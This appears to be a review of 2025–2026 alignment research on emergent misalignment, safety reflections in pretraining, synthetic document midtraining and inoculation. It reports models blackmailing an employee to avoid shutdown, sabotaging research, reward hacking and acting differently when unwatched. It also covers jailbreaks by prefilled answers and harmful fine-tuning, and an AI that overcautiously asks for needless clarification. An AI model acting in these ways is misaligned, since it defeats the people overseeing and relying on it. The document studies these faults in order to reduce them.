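Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it in one of two training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. Differences in training data probably explain some of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on medical data.

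They also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early kept at least 90% of the coding skill without significant misalignment on their test. But under hostile prompts, one model stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version, so early stopping may also hide some of the fault.

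Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) presents evidence that the model already contains a few directions in its activations that correspond to a bad character. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects made the misalignment worse. The variety that helps a filter learn to recognise harmful text may therefore be dangerous when an assistant learns to write it.

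The insecure answers were the same with and without the stated purpose, so nobody could predict the result from the answers alone. A dataset with harmful answers should therefore record who asked for them and why. How training uses the answers also matters. Constitutional AI discards the harmful first draft, and *Specalign* uses the bad answer only as the rejected half of a pair. Fine-tuning an assistant to reproduce harmful answers is riskier than either method.

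A related remedy is to use an inoculation prompt, which explicitly requests the bad behaviour during training so that the model will not show it otherwise. Clarke and colleagues tested this with examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, about as often as before training. When clean examples under a normal prompt made up four fifths of the training set, that rate rose to 15.7%. The remedy still worked under the normal prompt, where the rate did not rise.

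### MedSafetyWorld: unsafe answers from safe facts

A developer could try to avoid these problems by removing harmful content before pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of invented drugs and health outcomes. They trained 135-million-parameter models from scratch, so they knew every fact the models had seen.

Each fact links a drug to a safe or unsafe effect, and can be written forwards, from drug to effect, or in reverse, from effect to drug. Only reverse facts about unsafe effects count as harmful, since someone could learn from them how to hurt a person. For example, "heart failure can be caused by drug B" counts as harmful, but "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as a safe warning.

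After fine-tuning, all the models refused direct harmful requests. The researchers then tried to get around the refusals by supplying the first words of the answer or by fine-tuning the models on harmless data.

| Pretraining data | Attack success with first words supplied | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful facts removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful facts rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
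| All mentions of unsafe effects removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Harmful facts removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The training data for the models in the first row contained no harmful facts, but it did include the forward warnings, and the models learned from the safe examples how to reverse a fact. Removing every mention of an unsafe effect stopped the models from turning warnings into harmful facts, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

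The result is less surprising given that a reversed sentence states the same fact, so the first filter removed one wording of the information but left the information itself. The mistake is still realistic, because a filter that judges one passage at a time would rightly pass a list of side effects, which patients need.

### Inserted safety reflections

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Li and colleagues propose. A program divides each pretraining document into segments of, for example, up to 100 words. After each segment, it inserts a verdict from a small safety classifier, which is "Safe" or "Unsafe" plus the type of harm. After an unsafe verdict, it also inserts an end-of-text marker. The model learns to write such verdicts on its own output and to stop after an unsafe one. In MedSafetyWorld, this kept accuracy on safe questions at 75%.

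The researchers then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared it with a model trained on the same pages without reflections and with SafeLM, a model of the same size whose developers had filtered and rewritten its pretraining data. All three refused nearly all direct harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the two comparison models gave unsafe answers to more than 75% of harmful requests, while the model trained with reflections did so for 7%. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the rate of unsafe answers from the model trained with reflections was zero.

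These figures assume that the provider controls the fine-tuning. For every model, the researchers mixed about 30 of the original fine-tuning examples into the attacker's data. They also made the reflection model begin each answer with a verdict. Without these two measures, the reflection model's rate rose to 21% after fine-tuning on the mathematics and 80% after fine-tuning on the harmful answers. The method could therefore protect a model behind a company's fine-tuning service, but not one that anyone can download.

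The full method, which starts in pretraining, produced a model that recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for a model that learned reflections only in later training, but its precision was lower, at 95% compared with 98%. Since the verdicts come from a classifier, a type of harm that the classifier misses would appear as "Safe" throughout the pretraining data.

### Loss of variety and its effect on safety

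Harmless answers can also be a problem when they are too much alike. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt had 12 models answer the questions in Dolly, a general dataset with human-written answers. The generated answers were about three times as long as the human ones but less varied in wording, scoring 80 against 89 on a 100-point scale. They also introduced new words more slowly as the text grew longer. Their range of meanings was nearly as wide as that of the human answers.

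The researchers then fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on answers from humans, from one Llama model, or from four models of similar size. Models trained on the mixture predicted human-written text better than those trained on a single source, so mixing generators preserved some of the variety otherwise lost.

The effect on safety was less consistent. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the models harmful questions combined with known jailbreaks and looked for answers that were both harmful and well written, since these would be the most useful to an attacker. Across the four versions of the smaller Llama, 39% of answers met both criteria. The version trained on a single source produced 36% of these answers, compared with the 25% expected if each version had produced an equal share. Training on human answers also weakened refusals, but the harmful answers were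 often of poor quality.

Mixing generators did not reliably make the larger Llama safer. Its dangerous answers became more common as the generators in the mixture grew larger, but with a single generator they became less common when a medium-sized model replaced a small one. The researchers suggest that several large models may give conflicting examples of what to refuse. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that their mixtures also combined different styles and kinds of safety training. Developers who mix generators for variety should therefore measure refusals again.

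### Judges that prefer their own text

An unmodified Llama 3.1 70B graded all these answers for harm and quality, although it had also written some of the training data. The same study gives reason for caution about these grades. Schaffelder and Gatt had each Llama model choose between pairs of summaries of 100 news articles, written by the model itself, other models and people. They scored each choice from 0 to 1, as in Constitutional AI, and showed each pair in both orders. In the table, a positive number means the first kind of summary scored higher on average. The generated training data came from small models for the 8B judge and medium-sized models for the 70B judge.

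| Judge's fine-tuning data | 8B: own text over other text | 8B: model text over human text | 70B: own text over other text | 70B: model text over human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| One generator | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Four generators | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Human answers | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that human data works best against self-preference, but this may overstate the benefit for the smaller judge. After training on human answers, that judge gave every model's summaries almost exactly a 50% chance of winning, which would also happen if it could no longer tell good summaries from bad ones. The scores also don't separate bias from quality, since Llama's summaries may have been better than some of the others.

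Earlier work cited by the study found that judges favour their own text more when it is more predictable to them. A generator that also selects the data may therefore keep its most typical answers and reduce variety further. The preference for model text over human text is a more immediate problem for anyone who mixes the two. The 70B judge preferred model-written summaries by a wide margin after every kind of training, so using it to pick the best answers from a mixed dataset could remove much of the human writing included to correct the generator's faults.

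## Training on documents and reasons, 2025 to 2026

Constitutional AI, Self-Align and deliberative alignment all train an assistant on example answers. From 2025, developers also trained models on generated articles, stories and essays about how an AI should behave and why. In this method, called synthetic document training, the model learns to predict the text as it would in pretraining, without a chat format. Developers often do this in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the fine-tuning that turns the model into a chat assistant.

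Developers can use documents to explain which lesson they intend when training examples fit more than one. Suppose an assistant trains on 1,000 conversations in which it refuses to delete a customer's files without permission. It could learn to respect the customer's authority, or just to avoid deleting files. Both lessons fit the conversations, but only the first gives it a reason to refuse when someone asks it to copy private files without permission.

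### A constitution as source text

A generator needs a lot of source material to write thousands of different documents about one set of principles. In 2022, when Anthropic's researchers worked with lists of 16 principles, the constitution had fewer than 350 words, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). Lowet and Kurzeja counted 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens in the version that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

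The newer text also relies more on explanation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) contrast giving a model clear rules with cultivating values and judgement that it can apply where no rule fits. They think this contrast underlies some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec, which leans towards rules, and Claude's constitution, which leans towards judgement.

### Teaching Claude Why

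In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault that Anthropic had found in 2025. Models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas where they acted as agents, using tools without close supervision. Researchers call this behaviour agentic misalignment. In one test, a model handled a company's email, which showed that an employee was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to reveal the affair.

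Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have caused it, or safety training might have had a gap that left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of chats without tools. In a test, Claude Sonnet 4 was also much more likely to sabotage cancer research when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about a different AI.

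They also argue that reinforcement learning was not to blame, since misconduct kept falling during training. This argument is weaker because they ran only training environments aimed at harmlessness, which provides little evidence about the effects of training for other skills.

The main experiments fine-tuned Sonnet 4 and averaged its results on three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

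| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the model declines the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasons in the answers | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

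Training on the roughly 10,000 transcripts in the second row removed less than a third of the misconduct, even though every transcript shows the right action in a situation much like the tests. For the third row, the researchers generated the answers with an added system prompt instruction, such as to be honest and work within established rules. They deleted the instruction before training, as Self-Align deletes its principles. The new answers contained more discussion of ethics. In one, an assistant considers altering performance data, reasons that this would be falsification, and decides to object openly to the unfair measure instead.

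The gap between the two kinds of answer remained when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain it. The instruction could have changed other things besides the reasons, such as the tone of the answers, but the result is strong evidence that a good training example needs more than a correct action.

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One user, who runs cybersecurity for a power grid, asks whether to raise the share of the network that automated defences can affect without human approval from 10% to 20% or 25%. The 10% limit was set after an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a number. It suggests acting automatically only where the effects are small and easy to reverse, and asks whether the approval process could be faster.

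Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The study's introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, but its later comparisons imply about 1%.

Claude wrote both sides of these conversations. It made the user's request more realistic and drafted an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, and then a new instance of Claude rewrote the answer to better fit the relevant section. Skipping the edit to the request made no clear difference, but skipping the final rewrite left misconduct at 19%, close to the original model's 22%. Lowet and Kurzeja later reused these steps, with changes, for their constitutional adapters.

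Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the last step, and the advice format alone achieved little. This is surprising because, with test-like scenarios, an ethical instruction without a rewrite had been enough to reach 3%. Perhaps answers need to be better when the training situation is less like the test. The rewrite may also have improved the answers in ways unrelated to ethics, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasons.

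### A blind spot in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used the test-like scenarios to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 then had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training.

Released models differ in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the cause. The experimental versions of Sonnet 4 give better evidence because they share a starting point. In a broad automated assessment of conduct, the version trained on three million tokens of advice scored best overall at avoiding misaligned behaviour, ahead of versions trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

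In both the training scenarios and the tests, an agent with a strong goal finds an unethical shortcut. Training on the scenarios therefore improves test scores, whether or not the model behaves better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. For example, a developer who had only the blackmail test would have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was no longer misaligned.

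### Documents and stories

To teach the constitution itself, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for scepticism about AI progress, and then drafted and revised documents of each subtype. Its instructions were to express a range of attitudes, including criticism of the constitution, and not to use some common names, such as Chen and Sarah, to avoid repetition.

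Models recalled the constitution better after training on documents than after training on the same content as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suspect this is because models usually acquire knowledge from documents, whereas training on chats full of unfamiliar claims may teach an assistant to make things up.

Stories can also show a character's reasons. Claude wrote about 12,000 of them (30 million tokens), many about difficult everyday conversations in which an AI sets boundaries or stays calm. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories did not target blackmail. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

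The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large mixture of documents and stories. These experiments began with a base model that had only a little general fine-tuning, so the starting rate is higher than in the table and the two sets of results are not directly comparable. A 19% blackmail rate is still far too high, so documents are not sufficient on their own.

The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning in a smaller, Haiku-class model. But the trained models answered differently when asked what "you" believe than when asked what Claude believes, and some of this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

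### Model spec midtraining

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether documents can determine what a model learns from examples. They wrote two specifications that recommend the same tastes in cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, one on grounds of affordability and the other on grounds of American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one specification, then fine-tuned both on identical chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

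Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this experiment with six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed the lesson of the cheese chats or simply made the model more pro-American in general. If T is the strength of the value after a given combination of training, the combined effect is

T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

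Suppose the four values, in the same order, are 0.60, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.30. The combined effect is 0.10, so the documents and chats together raised T by 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects. If T with both had been 0.50, the combined effect would have been zero.

In the replication, only six of the 12 combinations of model and value showed a clearly positive effect, and one more was borderline. Llama showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each version once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged four runs, and some of the original data was unavailable. Even so, documents do not seem to control what a model learns as reliably as the original example suggests.

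The safety experiment was more convincing. Li and colleagues wrote a specification on self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification, then on single-turn conversations that followed it. In the tests, the model was in charge of a company's email and could harm people or leak data to avoid being replaced.

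| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Example answers with reasoning, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example answers | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues found nearly the same rates when they retested the released models. The test format was new to the models, but the specification already addresses the motives that the tests exploit. The result is therefore good evidence that what models learn from conversations carries over to their actions, but weaker evidence about dangers that the specification leaves out. On Qwen3, training on answers alone caught up with training that included documents when given up to 80,000 example answers, so documents may matter most when examples are scarce.

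Li and colleagues also compared three specifications that shared the same five rules. Adding explanations or more detailed subrules to the bare rules reduced misconduct. Explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, such reasoning fell from 20% of cases to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

### Alignment pretraining

Documents about AI may also do harm. Science fiction and safety research often describe machines that deceive people or resist control, and a model trained on such text might learn to predict that an AI will behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. Two of the mixtures contained about 1% generated documents.

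Each test question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any chat training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
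| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The matching documents are very close to the test. For each question in the first column, the generators wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and does the right thing. The 1,503 questions in the second column had no such documents, so the fall from 40% to 6% there shows that the models did more than memorise answers. But all the questions have the same two-choice form, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets.

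The difference remained after identical fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned documents. Oddly, the model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one. Training on the documents lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

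Tice and colleagues found that adding the documents only near the end of pretraining captured most of the benefit. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) present preliminary evidence for starting earlier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short first-person reflections, based on their own constitution, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. A three-billion-parameter model trained on the reflections from the start made risky choices in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than one trained on them only at the end. However, adding the reflections only at the end was enough to make the model resist jailbreaks.

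The advantage depended on fine-tuning with answers in the same style as the reflections. In early results from a smaller model, Minder, Jiao and colleagues found that just changing the marker for the assistant's turn could remove the protection against jailbreaks. The full study measured the models' values from the probabilities they assigned to fixed options, because the small models often hedged or refused when writing freely. It did not test reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the benefit would survive the training of a large commercial model.

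### Moving away from the training documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested Tice and colleagues' documents under harder conditions. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of aligned documents, a second on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then taught all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

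The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most tests of realistic chat, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests of agents, which measured rule-breaking and cheating at impossible coding tasks.

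OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may make the topic more salient to a model, whether the AI in the document behaves well or badly. This would also help explain why documents showing misaligned AI did not make Tice and colleagues' finished model worse.

A study of constitutional midtraining, which Baines and colleagues cite, found a different limit in models with 120 billion parameters. Training on documents generated from Anthropic's constitution reduced blackmail by about 18 percentage points compared with a control, and the reduction lasted through general fine-tuning and further training on school mathematics. The models also did better at first when values conflicted, when a user pressed them over two turns, and when a prompt implied that nobody was watching, but those advantages disappeared after fine-tuning. The benefit therefore lasted best for default behaviour and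 faded when the models had to withstand pressure within a conversation.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind described similar work on a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained it on documents about Gemini's good traits and on chats in which the assistant showed those traits. They then tested whether it would validate a simulated patient's delusions, break rules under pressure to perform, harm people to protect itself, or abandon its traits over five turns with an adversary. The chats helped on all four tests. The documents helped on most, and often added to the effect of the chats.

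The documents were also much harder to get right. The researchers worked for many weeks without positive results, and early versions badly damaged the model's abilities. Some models became worse at using tools, which can look like a refusal to do harm in a safety test. In early document training, the model's knowledge of its intended traits improved before its behaviour in conversation changed.

To teach the model when to ask for clarification, the researchers generated chats in which an assistant asked questions. The model then asked for clarification even when the user wanted to know what one plus one is. Each chat was reasonable on its own, but the dataset contained too many of the same kind. To help find such problems before training, the team now uses a model that scans batches of examples for recurring patterns, then counts them across the dataset.

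That check can also show which suspicions are wrong. The team suspected that opening with emotional validation encouraged delusions, so it removed answers that did this. The share of the model's answers with such openings fell from 26% to 20%, but the model confirmed delusions about as often as before.

### What later training can undo

Baines and colleagues built an artificial world in which later training could agree or conflict with the documents. In this world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a fair but complicated charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules lead to the same crew.

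When the rules later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter and repeated the fine-tuning. This time, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about the charter would not have revealed the change.

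Documents also only partly filled gaps in the examples. The charter had seven clauses that could decide a case, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of them. Documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing an AI applying them. If this is typical, documents help least in situations that developers cannot demonstrate, which is where developers most need them.

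The artificial setting may exaggerate the weakness, because a model's earlier training gives it no reason to follow a fictional charter. The researchers therefore ran a similar test on Li and colleagues' safety experiment. With no conflicting examples, documents and fine-tuning together left Qwen2.5 with a misconduct rate of 6%. When 2% of the examples contradicted the specification, the rate rose to 31%, which was still well below the 65% for fine-tuning without documents. When 20% contradicted it, the rate returned to the original model's 67%.

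Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find faults. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests run. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment. They hoped the documents would prevent this misalignment, as an inoculation prompt can.

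The model accepted the idea in conversation and defended it when challenged. But after learning to cheat on coding problems, it became more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without reading the documents. An inoculation prompt did prevent the wider misalignment. Documents worked as intended when they linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions that had no earlier connection to it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more predictably than override an old one.

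O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with a marker they invented to avoid old associations. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that unsafe behaviour belongs only where the marker appears, then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the marker present. When the marker was absent, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but no documents. The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and an ordinary inoculation prompt worked better.

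### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main experiments on document training.

| Study | What the documents describe | Training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and well-behaved AI characters | General chat, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Less blackmail, and the improvement lasted |
| Li and colleagues | Reasons not to cling to self-preservation | Answers that follow the same specification | Misconduct fell to 5% and 7% |
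| Tice and colleagues | AI systems making good choices | General fine-tuning and preference training | Large improvement on two-choice questions |
| OpenAI | AI systems making good choices | Reasoning, with no safety training | Small improvement on the same questions, none on average for agents |
| 120-billion-parameter study | Anthropic's constitution | General fine-tuning, then mathematics | Less blackmail, but no lasting benefit under pressure |
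| Google DeepMind | Gemini's good traits | Chats that show the same traits | Improvement on most tests |

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. OpenAI used the same documents as Tice and colleagues and still found an effect on their questions, but the effect faded when OpenAI gave the same models more realistic tests. Later training therefore cannot be the whole reason for the different conclusions.

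Later training matters too. Kutasov, Li and Google DeepMind's researchers all followed the documents with data that encouraged similar behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. Baines and colleagues compared methods of later training on a version of Gemma 4 that had been trained on documents about the charter. After fine-tuning on examples that fit both rules, the model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning on similar cases without written reasoning, the difference was eight points. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

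The content of the documents could be a third cause. OpenAI's documents are mostly accounts of an AI choosing between two actions, while Anthropic's discuss a whole character and the reasons for it. No study has compared the two under the same later training. Adding explicit reasoning to the documents made no lasting difference in the 120-billion-parameter study, and its researchers thought the added reasoning might have been too vague. This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's emphasis on reasons, but Anthropic's strongest evidence for reasons comes from chat answers.

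The results on blackmail are more consistent. OpenAI's model trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test than its other two models, even without safety training, and the constitutional documents reduced blackmail in both Anthropic's models and the 120-billion-parameter ones. This kind of data seems to reduce blackmail unusually well, so a developer who used blackmail as the main measure would overestimate how much the documents had improved a model's other behavior. Anthropic's test-like scenarios similarly made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was.
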